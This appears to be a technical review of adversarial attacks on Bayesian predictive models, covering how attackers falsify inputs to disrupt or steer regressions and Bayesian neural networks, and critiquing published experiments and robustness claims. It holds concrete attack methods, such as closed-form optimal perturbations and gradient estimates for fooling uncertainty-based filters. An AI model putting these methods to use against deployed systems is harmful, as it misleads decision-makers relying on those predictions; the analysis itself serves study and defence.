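Each genuine record adds one to ν, so 16 records would move the attacker from the first row of the table to the third if the average covariance matrix stayed the same. In practice, the records would shift that matrix somewhat, adding an error that the table leaves out.

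An attacker who treated the average covariance matrix as the true one would submit −0.5 at ρ = 0.5, like the white-box attacker. This looks better than careful Bayesian reasoning only because the guess happens to be exactly right. Averaged over all the models that the ν = 4 attacker considers possible, −1 scores 1.83 more than −0.5. Experiments that place the true model at the centre of the attacker's prior, as Caballero and colleagues' house-price experiment does, can't reveal this advantage. A fairer test would draw the decision-maker's model from the prior many times.

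### The value of perfect information

How much would the attacker gain by learning the model before choosing? Write f(z, θ) for the objective when the model's parameters are θ. An attacker who will learn θ first can expect the average of the best values, and one who won't has to settle for the best average value. The difference is the value of perfect information:

E[ max_z f(z, θ) ] − max_z E[ f(z, θ) ].

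The expected gain from knowing the model cannot be negative. Let z* be the record that the uninformed attacker submits. For any particular θ, the best record scores at least as well as z*, since the informed attacker could also submit z*. The same inequality therefore holds on average over θ.

An attacker who has t = 4 and thinks correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely submits −1, for an expected objective of 6.45. If the attacker learned that the correlation ρ was 0.9, the best input would still be −1. If the attacker learned that it was 0.7, the best input would be −0.32, which would raise the objective from −0.16 to 1.26. This gain of 1.42 has probability one half under the attacker's beliefs, so perfect information about ρ is worth 0.71.

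With t = 1, the same attacker would submit −1 under either correlation, so perfect information has no value. In general, it has no value when one record is best under every model the attacker considers possible. Tight limits on the inputs make this more likely, because the best record is then the same corner of the feasible region under many different models. Partial information, such as one leaked record, also has value only if it could change the attack.

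Information about a parameter can be valuable even if the parameter has no effect on the uninformed choice. Suppose the attacker knows that ρ is 0.5, can submit any input and is unsure only of the mean of Z, with κ = 5 and t = 1. The uninformed attacker submits −0.5 whatever κ is. An attacker who learned that the mean was m would submit 1.5m − 0.5 instead. Learning the mean is worth 1.5/κ on average, or 0.3 in this example.

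Caballero and colleagues conclude from the loan example that an attacker would benefit from recruiting an insider at the lender, and that the lender should guard against this. If the attacker can put a price on the objective, the value of perfect information is the most the insider's help could be worth. It doesn't measure the harm to the lender. In the two-variable example at ρ = 0.5, learning the model improves the attacker's objective by 0.17 but reduces the disruption from 0.667 to 0.375.

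## Results on house prices, loans and tracking

Caballero and colleagues ran white-box and grey-box attacks on a set of house prices, a loan record and the sensor readings of a moving object. They attacked a single true record in each experiment, so another month, applicant or path might give different results.

| | House prices | Loan | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 4 county prices | 1 interest rate | 22 coordinates and 22 velocities |
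| Inputs | 11 county prices | 7 figures about the applicant | 22 sensor readings |
| Limit on each change | $15,000 | 10% of the figure | A percentage of the reading |
| What the grey-box attacker doesn't know | All averages and covariances | Coefficients, noise variance, averages and covariances of the figures | Starting averages and all variances |
| Comparison | True record, random noise | True record, random noise | True record |

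The random-noise baseline adds a uniformly random amount to each input, within the attacker's limits. Caballero and colleagues publish one noisy record for the house prices and one for the loan.

None of the experiments includes a detector. They account for plausibility only in the attacker's objective, and the published tables don't give D² for any attack, so readers can't tell which false records would have passed a filter. The experiments also don't include the decisions to set a tax, price a loan or redirect an aircraft, so disruption is the only measure of damage.

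### House prices in Arizona

In January 2000 the property company Zillow had home values for 11 of Arizona's 15 counties. The decision-maker wants estimates for the other four, perhaps to assess taxes, and gets them from a 15-variable Gaussian fitted to 82 later months. The grey-box attacker's beliefs about this model are imprecise but correct on average, and both attackers weight disruption and plausibility equally. The table shows the estimates from four sets of submitted prices.

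| Submitted prices | Yuma | Cochise | Apache | La Paz | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True record | $98,000 | $45,000 | $109,000 | $41,000 | 0 |
| White-box attack | $88,000 | $75,000 | $77,000 | $48,000 | 255.3 |
| Grey-box attack, 10,000 sampled models | $89,000 | $75,000 | $77,000 | $48,000 | 256.8 |
| Failed gradient search | $92,000 | $36,000 | $93,000 | $30,000 | 3.9 |

A disruption of 255 is a shift of 22.6 standard deviations in the weighted combination of estimates that moves most. The model assigns very little uncertainty to its predictions, probably because county prices rose and fell together in the months it was fitted to.

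Not knowing the model put the attacker at almost no disadvantage here. Both attackers moved the same eight prices to the same limits, and their choices for the other three differed by at most $600. Even with 25 sampled models, which took 0.4 seconds, the grey-box attack reached a disruption of 256.3. The limits are tight enough and the attacker's beliefs about the pattern of correlations are accurate enough that nearly the same corner of the feasible region is best under both objectives. Grey-box disruption is slightly higher in every sampled run, which Caballero and colleagues attribute to the prior.

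Gradient ascent was slower and less reliable. Seven of nine runs reached a disruption between 257 and 260, one reached 206, and one reached only 3.9. The worst run used the smallest steps, so it may have triggered the stopping rule too early.

That failed run lowered all 11 prices by the full $15,000. No feasible record is further from the true prices in straight-line distance, yet the white-box attack caused 66 times as much disruption. The model can readily account for a general fall in prices, which lowers all four estimates together. The white-box attack raised prices in some counties and lowered them in others, which raised the estimates for Cochise and La Paz and lowered those for Yuma and Apache.

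The two attacks would also hurt different decisions. The white-box attack raised the Cochise estimate by two thirds and cut the Apache estimate by 29%, but the average of the four estimates fell by only about $1,000. The failed attack, which had a disruption of 3.9, lowered that average by about $10,500, or 14%, so it would do more harm to a state official who needed only the average. Zillow had no January 2000 values for these counties, so the experiment can't show whether either attack made the estimates less accurate.

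### A lucky random baseline

The random-noise record had a disruption of 109, or 14.8 standard deviations. Taken at face value, this result means that random noise produces about two thirds of the white-box shift and requires no knowledge of the model.

However, the published noise record looks unusual. It moves each of the 11 prices in the same direction as the white-box attack does, which independent random changes would do once in 2,048 draws. Caballero and colleagues don't say how many draws they made, so they may have kept the best of many or been lucky. A typical noisy record probably disrupts the estimates much less, since the 11 equal cuts had so little effect. An average over a thousand draws would have better shown what the attacker gains from knowing the model.

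### Four other priors

Caballero and colleagues repeated the grey-box house-price attack with four other priors, sampling 1,000 models for each. The table shows what the attacker believes on average under each prior, calculated from the prior's parameters.

| Believed average prices | Believed covariance matrix, on average | ν | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True, plus independent variation in each county | 18 | 58.4 |
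| True | True | 19 | 257.6 |
| Half the true values | A quarter of the true matrix | 18 | 309.9 |
| Twice the true values | A tenth of the true matrix | 36 | 38.5 |

The prior with ν = 19 multiplies the fitted covariance matrix by three. The mean of the distribution is this scaled matrix divided by ν − p − 1, which is also three, so this attacker's beliefs are again correct on average. As expected, the attack hardly changes.

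In the first row, the attacker adds an identity matrix, with prices measured in hundreds of thousands of dollars. On average, this gives each county's price extra independent variation with a standard deviation of about $71,000, more than the price in Greenlee County. The attacker therefore thinks that county prices move together much less than they do. The attack raises prices in Pima, Mohave and Graham counties, where the white-box attack lowers them, and disruption falls to 58.

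The last two attackers have the correct correlations, because multiplying the true covariance matrix by a constant leaves them unchanged. Their main mistake is about average prices, which affects what they consider plausible. Houses were much cheaper in January 2000 than in the months on which the model is based, so an attacker who halves the true averages probably finds the real record fairly plausible and has little reason to limit the attack. An attacker who doubles them finds the record very implausible and uses much of the permitted change to make it more plausible. The weights may also contribute, since they depend on normalising constants that Caballero and colleagues may have recalculated for each prior.

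The attacker with the halved averages caused more disruption than the white-box attacker (310 against 255), but the attack wasn't better by the attacker's own standard, which also counts plausibility. The white-box attacker could have submitted the same record, since it lies within the same limits. The solver chose another one because, under the true model, the extra disruption would have reduced plausibility too much. This explanation holds only as far as the solver's approximation is good, since the solver doesn't guarantee the best answer. The attacker with the halved averages unknowingly took a larger risk of detection. If the decision-maker has no detector, the 310 attack is more harmful.

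The objective values published with these attacks can't be used to compare them, because each value is calculated from that attacker's own beliefs, and wrong beliefs can produce a high value. The attack with a disruption of 38 has the highest value, 1.457, and the one with a disruption of 310 has the lowest, −0.996.

### The loan

The applicant in the loan example is the first of 10,000 borrowers in OpenIntro's *loans_full_schema*, a public dataset from Lending Club. The dataset covers only loans that the platform made, so a regression fitted to it can predict the rate on a loan but not whether a falsified application would have been refused.

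*Linear regression with multiple predictors*, an OpenIntro textbook chapter on the same data, lists this borrower's actual rate as 14.07%. The lender's model predicted 12.7% from the true figures, an error more than twice the 0.6 points that the white-box attack added. The model leaves out the length of the loan, which is the best single predictor of the rate among those the textbook tries.

| Attack | Credit balance submitted (true value $38,767) | Last figure submitted (true value 92.9) | Disruption |
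|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | $38,272 | 102.2 | 0.007 |
| Random noise | $36,101 | 100.3 | 0.0047 |
| Grey-box, 25 models | $34,890 | 91.7 | 0.00006 |
| Grey-box, 100 models | $34,890 | 95.6 | 0.00008 |
| Grey-box, 500 models | $34,890 | 94.7 | 0.0007 |
| Grey-box, 2,500 models | $42,644 | 94.7 | 0.00001 |
| Grey-box, 10,000 models | $34,890 | 94.4 | 0.0006 |

Random noise caused nearly seven times as much disruption as the best grey-box run. The run with 10,000 models moved the estimated rate to 12.5%, a shift one third as large as the white-box attack's.

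Caballero and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every attack beat random noise on the objective. This comparison mixes two scales, because they score the noise under the true model and the grey-box attacks under the attacker's beliefs. They don't report how the grey-box records score under the true model.

### Why the grey-box loan attack failed

The loan attacker mostly maximises plain distance from the true record, because the identity matrix dominates E[Q] = 2ββᵀ + I. In this example too, moving the record further does not reliably disrupt the prediction more, because changes to different figures can cancel out in the predicted rate.

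The identity matrix comes from the attacker's uncertainty about the coefficients. The prior centres them on their true values but gives each a standard deviation of about 0.8, so an extra $1,000 of income could easily raise or lower the rate by 0.8 percentage points. *More on LS regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, fits a regression to the same loans in which an extra $1,000 of income lowers the rate by 0.006 points. That model uses different predictors, but the attacker's standard deviation is still more than a hundred times the size of this effect, so it hardly matters that the prior is centred on the true values.

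The attacker's prior also seems to be wrong about the noise variance. This is inferred from rounded figures, because the paper doesn't report the fitted variance. A shift of 0.6 points with a disruption of 0.007 implies a variance of 0.6²/(2 × 0.007), or about 26, but with rounding it could be anywhere from 17 to 38. The textbook data narrow this range, because the rates have a variance of 25.0 and a fitted regression should leave no more than that unexplained. OpenIntro's model leaves 18.5, and the regression with the income coefficient leaves about 23. The prior has a mean of 2/3 and gives a variance above 17 a probability of less than one in 100,000. Caballero and colleagues describe the attacker's beliefs as centred on the true model, but this appears not to hold for the noise variance, though it does appear to hold for everything else.

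Correcting the noise variance wouldn't fix the attack. The prior ties the spread of the coefficients to σ², so σ² cancels and the identity matrix stays the same whatever the attacker believes about the noise. The other part would shrink from 2ββᵀ to roughly 0.04ββᵀ, giving the attacker even less reason to favour changes that affect the rate. The attacker instead needs a tighter prior on the coefficients. For the changes in the white-box attack, dividing the prior covariance by 1,000 would reduce the identity term's contribution from 230 to 0.23, compared with 0.7 from the true coefficients.

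An attacker could get such a prior by downloading the loan data and fitting a regression. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much an attacker would gain from an insider at the lender.

### An impossible percentage and a figure that jumps

The white-box attack and the grey-box attack with 10,000 models use nearly the same values for five of the seven figures, so the gap between 12.1% and 12.5% must come from the other two, the credit balance and the last figure. In the larger regression in *More on LS regression*, $1,000 of credit balance changes the rate by only 0.007 points, which suggests that nearly all of the gap comes from the last figure.

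The dataset lists a loan of $28,000 for this borrower, which confirms that the paper swapped its last two labels and that the last figure is a percentage. The random noise also raised this percentage above 100, so a cap at 100 would have ruled out the two most disruptive records in the table. If the attacker had stopped at 100, the white-box attack's advantage over the grey-box attack would have shrunk by roughly a quarter.

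The credit balance goes to its lower limit in four of the grey-box runs and to its upper limit in the run with 2,500 models. Disruption is symmetric about the true record, so raising every figure counts the same as lowering every figure by equal amounts. Under the true Q, the attacker has to coordinate the directions of the changes so that their effects on the rate add up. Under a matrix close to the identity, each figure contributes separately, and the attacker can reverse one change without losing expected disruption. Only the plausibility penalty and the small 2ββᵀ term favour one direction, and a little sampling error can outweigh them. The reversal weakened the attack, and this run caused the least disruption of all. An attacker who used the exact expectations instead of sampled ones would avoid the problem.

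Small differences between the grey-box runs are not very reliable in any case. In the runs with 25, 100, 500 and 10,000 models, the attacker submits the same figures to within a dollar, except for the debt ratio and the last percentage. In a linear regression, the shifts in any three of these runs therefore determine the shift in the fourth. The four published disruptions are inconsistent with this, whichever direction the rate moved in each run, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. All four disruptions are far below the white-box value.

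### Tracking a moving object

The object in the third experiment moves about two units east and one unit north per time step. Caballero and colleagues plot the false paths that attackers would submit with disruption weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but they publish no disruption values. The larger limit on each reading is 50%, and they give the smaller limit as 10% in the text but 25% in the captions.

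With a disruption weight of 0.1, the white-box attacker stayed fairly close to the true readings. The other attacks fell into two types:

| Disruption weight | Smaller limit | 50% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Different path, similar speed | Similar path, lower speed |
| 0.9 | Similar path, lower speed | Different path, similar speed |

Caballero and colleagues interpret this as a balance between hiding where the object is and hiding how fast it moves. If so, the reversal between the columns is odd, because giving disruption more weight moves the attack from a false path to a false speed under one limit and from a false speed to a false path under the other.

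The structure of the model offers a simpler explanation, though this is an inference and not part of the paper. The model treats eastward and northward motion as independent, so the disruption is the sum of one part for each direction. Each part is symmetric, so an attacker who has lowered all the northward readings could raise them by the same amounts instead, with exactly the same disruption.

If the limit is 50% and the attacker halves every reading, the object seems to follow the same line at half the speed. If the attacker instead halves the eastward readings and raises the northward ones by half, the object seems to head 56 degrees north of east instead of 27, and its speed falls only from 2.2 to 1.8. The second attack causes as much disruption as the first, but it mainly falsifies the path rather than the speed.

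Only plausibility can break the tie. The model's expected readings are 0, 2, 4 and so on to the east and 0, 1, 2 and so on to the north, and each true reading is within 0.4 of its expected value, so moving the readings up or down is almost equally plausible. Small changes in the weights, the limits or how the solver searches could therefore switch the attack from one type to the other.

The grey-box attacker's beliefs about the starting averages centre on the true values with a variance of 1, and its beliefs about the variances are also correct on average. Even so, its attacks looked different. Under both limits and all three weights, the attacker moved the readings further north and less far east, and the larger limit simply allowed larger changes. Caballero and colleagues suggest that disruption may dominate even at a weight of 0.1, or that the two aims conflict less for this attacker.

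Neither suggestion explains why the direction never varied, but sampling error could. The attacker averaged 1,000 sampled models. The average starting velocity in a sample of that size is typically off by about 0.03 units per step, which adds up to 0.3 units by the last reading. That is about as large as the gaps between the true readings and the expected path, so it could easily determine which of two nearly equal attacks appears better. If Caballero and colleagues used the same sample for every setting, the error would have pushed all six attacks in the same direction, and a new sample might send the false path south.

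## Steering one prediction or reshaping the whole distribution

Merely disrupting a prediction doesn't control where it moves, so an attacker who wants a particular result needs a target. Arce and colleagues distinguish two kinds of targeted attack. A point attack steers one summary of the prediction, such as its mean, to a chosen value, while a distribution attack steers the whole predictive distribution, including its spread, towards a chosen one.

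The point attack works on any average over the predictive distribution, E[g(z, Y)]. This is the predicted mean if g is Y, the probability of exceeding a threshold if g is 1 when Y exceeds it and 0 otherwise, and the expected profit if g is a profit. The attacker picks a target value G* and submits the feasible z that brings E[g(z, Y)] closest to it. In a distribution attack, the attacker must specify a complete target distribution, which few attackers need to do, and minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from that target to the predictive distribution. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, make the same point about poisoned training data, where an attacker typically cares about a few summaries or a single decision.

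Aiming for a target prediction can also make the search easier. Maximising disruption is hard in general because the objective curves upwards in some directions. In a linear regression, the squared distance between the predicted mean and a target is convex in z, so minimising it is a convex problem for any number of inputs. The problem stays convex with an added penalty on D², the squared distance from the average record.

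In a Gaussian model with fixed parameters and one unknown, the two aims are equivalent. The attacker can't change the variance, so they get closest to any normal target distribution by moving the mean as close as possible to the target's mean. The aims differ when the inputs also affect the variance, as they do in a Bayesian regression.

### The point attack on a linear regression

In a Bayesian linear regression, the predicted mean at input z is bᵀz, where b contains the posterior means of the coefficients. Let y* be the target and α = y* − bᵀz′ the gap between the target and the prediction from the true record. A change of r in the record reduces the gap to α − bᵀr. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an attacker with an L2 limit of ε can shift the mean by at most ε‖b‖₂, where ‖b‖₂ = √(Σbᵢ²), and so can reach the target exactly when |α| ≤ ε‖b‖₂. The best change is

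r = αb/‖b‖₂² if the target is within reach, and r = sign(α) εb/‖b‖₂ if it is not.

Under an L∞ limit, the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖b‖₁, takes the place of ‖b‖₂:

r = α sign(b)/‖b‖₁ if the target is within reach, and r = ε sign(α) sign(b) if it is not.

Here sign(b) replaces each coefficient with 1, −1 or 0. When no change within the limit can reach the target, the attacker makes one of the two most disruptive changes allowed, and the target determines only which one.

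Arce and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 simulated records, in which two independent standard normal inputs have coefficients of −1 and 2 and the noise variance is 1. With this much data, b is very close to (−1, 2), so ‖b‖₂ is about 2.24 and ‖b‖₁ is about 3. The attacker wants to raise a predicted mean from −0.5 to 3, a gap of 3.5. The table applies the formulas to this case.

| Limit ε | Predicted mean, L2 limit | Predicted mean, L∞ limit |
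|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.85 | 3 (target reached) |
| 2 | 3 (target reached) | 3 |

Under the L2 limit, the attacker needs a change of 1.57, which lowers the first input by 0.7 and raises the second by 1.4. Under the L∞ limit, a change of 1.17 in each input is enough.

These figures don't match the published experiment. Arce and colleagues report that an L2 change of about 0.2 moved the mean from −0.5 to 1.9, and that a change of about 0.3 reached the target. With coefficients of −1 and 2, a change of 0.2 can move the mean by at most 0.45, and reaching 1.9 takes a change of 1.07. Both published changes would fit coefficients with a norm of about 12.

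The likely explanation is that the researchers rescaled each input to run from 0 to 1. A thousand draws from a standard normal distribution typically span about 6.5 units, so rescaling would multiply the coefficients by 6.5 and raise their norm to about 14. The paper doesn't mention rescaling for this experiment, but the starting points it gives lie between 0 and 1, as do the figures for a wine in a later experiment. If so, a change of 0.2 is larger than it sounds, because it is a fifth of an input's whole range.

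### Working from posterior samples

For most Bayesian models, nobody can write down the predictive distribution, and the attacker can only draw parameter values from the posterior. Arce and colleagues therefore use gradient descent with estimated gradients. For a point attack, the squared distance from the target has the gradient

2 (μ(z) − G*) ∇μ(z), where μ(z) = E[g(z, Y)].

Both factors are averages that the attacker can estimate from samples. In each round, the attacker does the following:

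1. Draw parameter values from the posterior and an outcome from each, and average g over them to estimate how far the prediction is from the target.
2. Draw a fresh set of samples to estimate how the prediction responds to each input.
3. Multiply the two estimates and move the record a small step against the result.
4. If the record has left the feasible region, move it to the nearest feasible point.

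The second set of samples has to be independent of the first. Otherwise the errors in the two estimates would be correlated, and their product would be wrong on average.

The distribution attack needs a more elaborate correction. The predictive density at an outcome y is an average of densities over the posterior, and the gradient of its logarithm is one average divided by another:

E[∇p(y | z, γ)] / E[p(y | z, γ)],

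where γ stands for the model's parameters. Replacing each average with a sample average gives a biased answer even if the two samples are independent, because the average of a reciprocal is not the reciprocal of the average. Suppose the density at y is 0.1 under half of the posterior's parameter values and 0.3 under the other half. The true average is 0.2, and its reciprocal is 5. An attacker who draws one parameter value gets a reciprocal of 10 or 3.33, which is 6.67 on average. With two draws the average falls to 5.83. Larger samples shrink the bias but never remove it.

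Arce and colleagues remove the bias in the gradient estimate with multilevel Monte Carlo. They write the exact gradient as the estimate from a small sample plus an infinite series of corrections, each equal to the expected effect of doubling the sample. In the example, the first estimate averages 6.67, the first correction averages −0.83, and the later corrections add another −0.83 in total. The attacker can't compute the whole series, but can pick one term at random, compute only that term and divide it by the probability of picking it. The result equals the exact series on average. If the attacker picks the large samples rarely enough, the average amount of computation per round is finite.

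This correction adds noise, because a rare term has a large effect when the attacker picks it. The noise may have weakened some of the attacks on real data.

### Why the spread is harder to move than the mean

In the Bayesian regression with known noise variance σ², the predictive variance at input z is

σ² + zᵀVz,

where V is the posterior covariance matrix of the coefficients. As in the earlier example with one input, the attacker can change only the second term, which comes from having limited data.

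How much this term can grow follows from a short approximation. If the prior is weak and the inputs average zero, V is roughly σ²Σ_ZZ⁻¹/n for n training records. The predictive variance is then roughly

σ² (1 + D²/n).

The same D² determines how plausible the record looks, so the attacker can raise the variance only by submitting an unusual record. With two inputs, the 5% threshold is a D² of 6.0. An attacker who stays below it can raise the variance by at most 0.6% if the model has 1,000 training records, and by about 60% if it has 10.

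Arce and colleagues set the attacker a much more ambitious target, a distribution with the same mean and four times the variance. By this approximation, the attacker needs a D² of about 3n, which is 3,000 with 1,000 records. Even with 10 records it is 30, or 5.5 standard deviations from the average. In their experiment with 10 records, an attacker who moved a typical record by 1 unit fell short of the target, which fits this estimate.

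Making the model overconfident is harder still. The variance can't fall below σ², so an attacker who moves a record to the average removes only the small term D²/n.

An attacker can change the spread of the prediction more easily when the inputs are nearly collinear. In a further experiment with 1,000 records, Arce and colleagues drew the two inputs from a distribution with a correlation of about 0.99. Because they almost always rise and fall together, the data contain little information about what happens when one rises and the other falls. The coefficients remain uncertain in that direction, so shifting the inputs that way increases the variance. An attack with ε = 2 visibly widened the prediction, whereas an equally large attack on uncorrelated inputs left the variance unchanged.

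Collinearity helps an attacker who may move the record a fixed distance, but not one who has to keep D² below a threshold. This is because moving against a strong correlation raises D² very quickly, and the approximation above holds whether or not the inputs are correlated.

The collinear experiment also suggests that the inputs were rescaled. On the original scale, the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction is 0.134, so moving a record 2 units in that direction gives a D² of 30. With 1,000 records, this raises the predictive variance by only 3%. If the inputs were scaled from 0 to 1, a 2-unit move could roughly quadruple the predictive variance, even allowing for the prior on the coefficients. It would also take the record far outside the range of the data.

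The collinear attack shifted the mean too, although the target had the original mean. Arce and colleagues suggest that the gain in spread compensated for this. The formula for the divergence supports them. For one unknown, with m_A and s_A² as the target's mean and variance and m and s² as the prediction's, it is

½ [ ln(s²/s_A²) + (s_A² + (m_A − m)²)/s² − 1 ].

The prediction's variance s² divides the squared error in the mean, so the same error adds less to the divergence when the prediction is wider. If the attacker quadruples the variance, an error of one original standard deviation adds 0.125 instead of 0.5.

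### Wine, buildings and Californian houses

Arce and colleagues ran both attacks on linear regressions fitted to three public datasets: the quality scores of 4,898 white wines, the heating loads of 768 buildings, and median house values in 20,640 Californian districts. The target for the point attack was twice the average response. The target for the distribution attack had twice the mean of the original prediction and four times its variance. The table shows how far the predictions remained from their targets, as root-mean-square averages over test records.

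| Dataset | Gap in the mean, no attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | Divergence from target, no attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Heating load | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| House values | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The point attacks behave as the closed form predicts. The attacker reduces the wine gap by 1.87 with a change of 0.2 and by 4.55 with a change of 0.5. The reduction is nearly proportional to the change and implies a coefficient norm of about 9. For the heating loads, the norm is about 5. The house-value attacker has nearly reached the target at 0.2, so allowing a larger change makes little difference.

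The attacks also made the predictions less accurate. The typical error on the wine scores rose from 0.90 to 4.75 at ε = 0.5. On the house values, it rose from 0.80 to 2.31 at ε = 0.2, and then levelled off at 2.37 because the attacker stopped at the target.

The wine target is impossible, however, because Arce and colleagues say the scores run from 3 to 8, and a gap of 5.94 puts the target near 12. At ε = 0.5, the average predicted score is about 10.5. Anyone who looked at the output would notice scores that high, so a target such as 7.5 would have been a better test of what a dishonest winery could gain.

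On the house values, the attack with ε = 0.2 almost certainly moved the mean and left the spread as it was. If an attacker shifts the mean all the way to the target but leaves the variance unchanged, the divergence formula gives ½(ln ¼ + 4 − 1), or 0.81, and this attack reached 0.82. The divergence between the attacked and original predictions was 2.85, close to the 3.2 that a full shift of the mean would produce.

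At ε = 0.5, the prediction for house values was no closer to the target, but its divergence from the original had risen from 2.85 to 11.35. Shifting the mean to the target can't produce such a large divergence, so the spread had probably changed as well.

The wine result suggests that the search failed to find the best distribution attack. Without an attack, the difference in means accounts for about 19.2 of the divergence of 20.0. The point attack with ε = 0.5 cut that difference to less than a quarter of its original size, which should reduce its contribution to about 1 and the total divergence to about 2. The distribution attack was meant to minimise the divergence but only reduced it to 8.4. The two attacks' targets differ slightly for individual wines, but not enough to explain this gap. An attacker who wanted to match the whole target distribution would have done better here to aim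 only at the mean.

### A winery that misreports its wine

In a more complex example, a winery reports 11 chemical measurements to a rating agency, which predicts quality with a small Bayesian neural network that has one hidden layer of three neurons. Arce and colleagues assume that a bottle of quality y is worth exp(y²/100) minus its production cost, so value rises faster than quality. The true measurements give an expected value of about 1.4, but the winery wants the agency to calculate 3.

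A change of 0.5 was enough to reach the target. The comparison method, a single gradient step that changes every measurement by ε, needed a larger ε and gave less stable results. The comparison favored the single step, which moves the record 3.3 times as far as the main attack is allowed to. The single step also always uses the full ε, so it can't stop at the target.

This target is unrealistic too. Even with no production cost, a wine with the top score of 8 would be worth only 1.9, and a value of 3 would require a score of about 10.5. The network can predict such scores because it models quality as a normal variable with no upper limit.

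For ε = 0.3, Arce and colleagues publish the changes to each measurement. The attacker changed all 11 measurements under an L2 limit and six under an L1 limit, where one measurement accounted for more than half of the allowed change. Both attacks made the fourth measurement negative, lowering it from 0.006 to −0.075 in the L1 case. If the measurements run from 0 to 1, as they appear to, no wine in the data has a value that low. The distance limit did not prevent this, and the attacks include no penalty for implausible records.

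The winery could also try to raise both the predicted quality and the uncertainty about it. With ε = 0.7 and a target of twice the mean and four times the variance, the attack raised the mean a lot and the variance noticeably. The probability that the wine scores above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. A point attack could have aimed at that probability directly.

Arce and colleagues repeated the wine attacks with a less informed attacker, and most of them still worked.

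### Uncertainty about handwritten digits

A decision-maker may use a model's uncertainty to spot inputs unlike its training data, and an attacker can target that uncertainty too. Arce and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network to recognise handwritten digits, using variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution that is easier to fit. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the ten class probabilities, which is 0 when one digit has probability 1 and 2.3 when all ten are equally likely. The entropy was mostly low for genuine digits and higher for images of the letters A to J, which were not in the training data, so a filter could use it to set aside most of the letters.

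The attacker raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters. With ε = 0.5, the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an image, changes each pixel by less than 2% of its range. When a filter kept only the images with the lowest entropy, accuracy on those images fell sharply at every threshold.

The uncertainty was much easier to change here than in the regressions because a classifier's noise depends on the input, whereas the regressions have constant noise. A smudged digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 has high entropy even if the network's weights are known exactly. The attacker can therefore change the entropy by moving an image towards or away from the boundary between two digits, without leaving the range of the training data.

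Lowering the entropy of predictions for letters was harder than raising it for digits, possibly because disagreement among the sampled networks is enough to raise entropy, while lowering it requires nearly all of them to become confident in the same wrong digit.

For a classifier, the two kinds of attack are also nearly the same. The ten class probabilities make up the whole predictive distribution, so a point attack on all ten has the same target as a distribution attack and differs only in how it measures distance. The two performed about equally well on the letters, but the distribution attack did better on the digits.

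### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks by nature?

Some researchers have argued that Bayesian neural networks are robust without any special defence. The most developed argument is a proof by Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. Images of digits occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines a network's output on that surface but not immediately outside it, so an ordinary network's output can change steeply as an image leaves the surface, and attackers exploit these slopes. A Bayesian network averages over many sets of weights. Bortolussi and colleagues prove that in an infinitely wide network, the slopes off the surface cancel out on average, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow in those directions.

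The proof assumes normal priors on the weights, data that lie on a flat surface, and an average over the true posterior. It also covers only slopes that lead off the surface. When genuine records vary in every direction, as in the simulated regression with two independent inputs, there is no such surface, and averaging over the posterior doesn't prevent the attacker from moving the mean by ε‖b‖₂.

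The experimental evidence for robustness has held up poorly. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind an earlier version of this work and found that the attacks were faulty. The code averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient for their average prediction. Numerical overflow then turned many gradients into zeros, and the code also applied the function that produces class probabilities twice. The original work had reported 97% accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the true posterior if it runs long enough. With the errors corrected, accuracy fell to 2.2%. For variational inference, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

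They then trained networks of their own. The table shows the accuracy of small convolutional networks on digits and on pictures of clothing.

| Training method | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | Clothing, clean | Clothing, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary, non-Bayesian | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

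The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one. Smaller perturbations didn't reveal a significant difference either.

Feng and colleagues accept the theory for infinitely wide networks and dispute only that it explains the experiments. Approximate posteriors may partly explain why the theory doesn't carry over to them. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth, in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, found that variational inference and other common approximations update inconsistently and forget old data when new data arrive. But Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest practical method to exact inference, failed too. Finite width and the curved surfaces on which real images lie therefore probably matter as well.

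The article by Bortolussi and colleagues is dated later than the criticism by Feng and colleagues but doesn't address it. The journal accepted the article in March 2024, a month before the criticism was published, and the article's attacks still average the gradients of 50 sampled networks. Bortolussi and colleagues also report that their networks resisted an attack that needs no gradients from the model. This is better evidence, because errors in the gradients can't directly explain that result. But the attack estimates slopes by making small changes to the image, so outputs that barely respond to such changes would probably hamper it too.

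A Bayesian network might still detect an attack by becoming uncertain. Feng and colleagues tested this with an attack that makes the network misclassify an image, then lowers its uncertainty about the wrong answer. Half of the test images had been attacked, and the network discarded those it was least certain about. On their measure, a perfect detector scores 87.5% and random discarding scores 50%. Three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27% on digits because they discarded the genuine images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on digits but only 41% on clothing.

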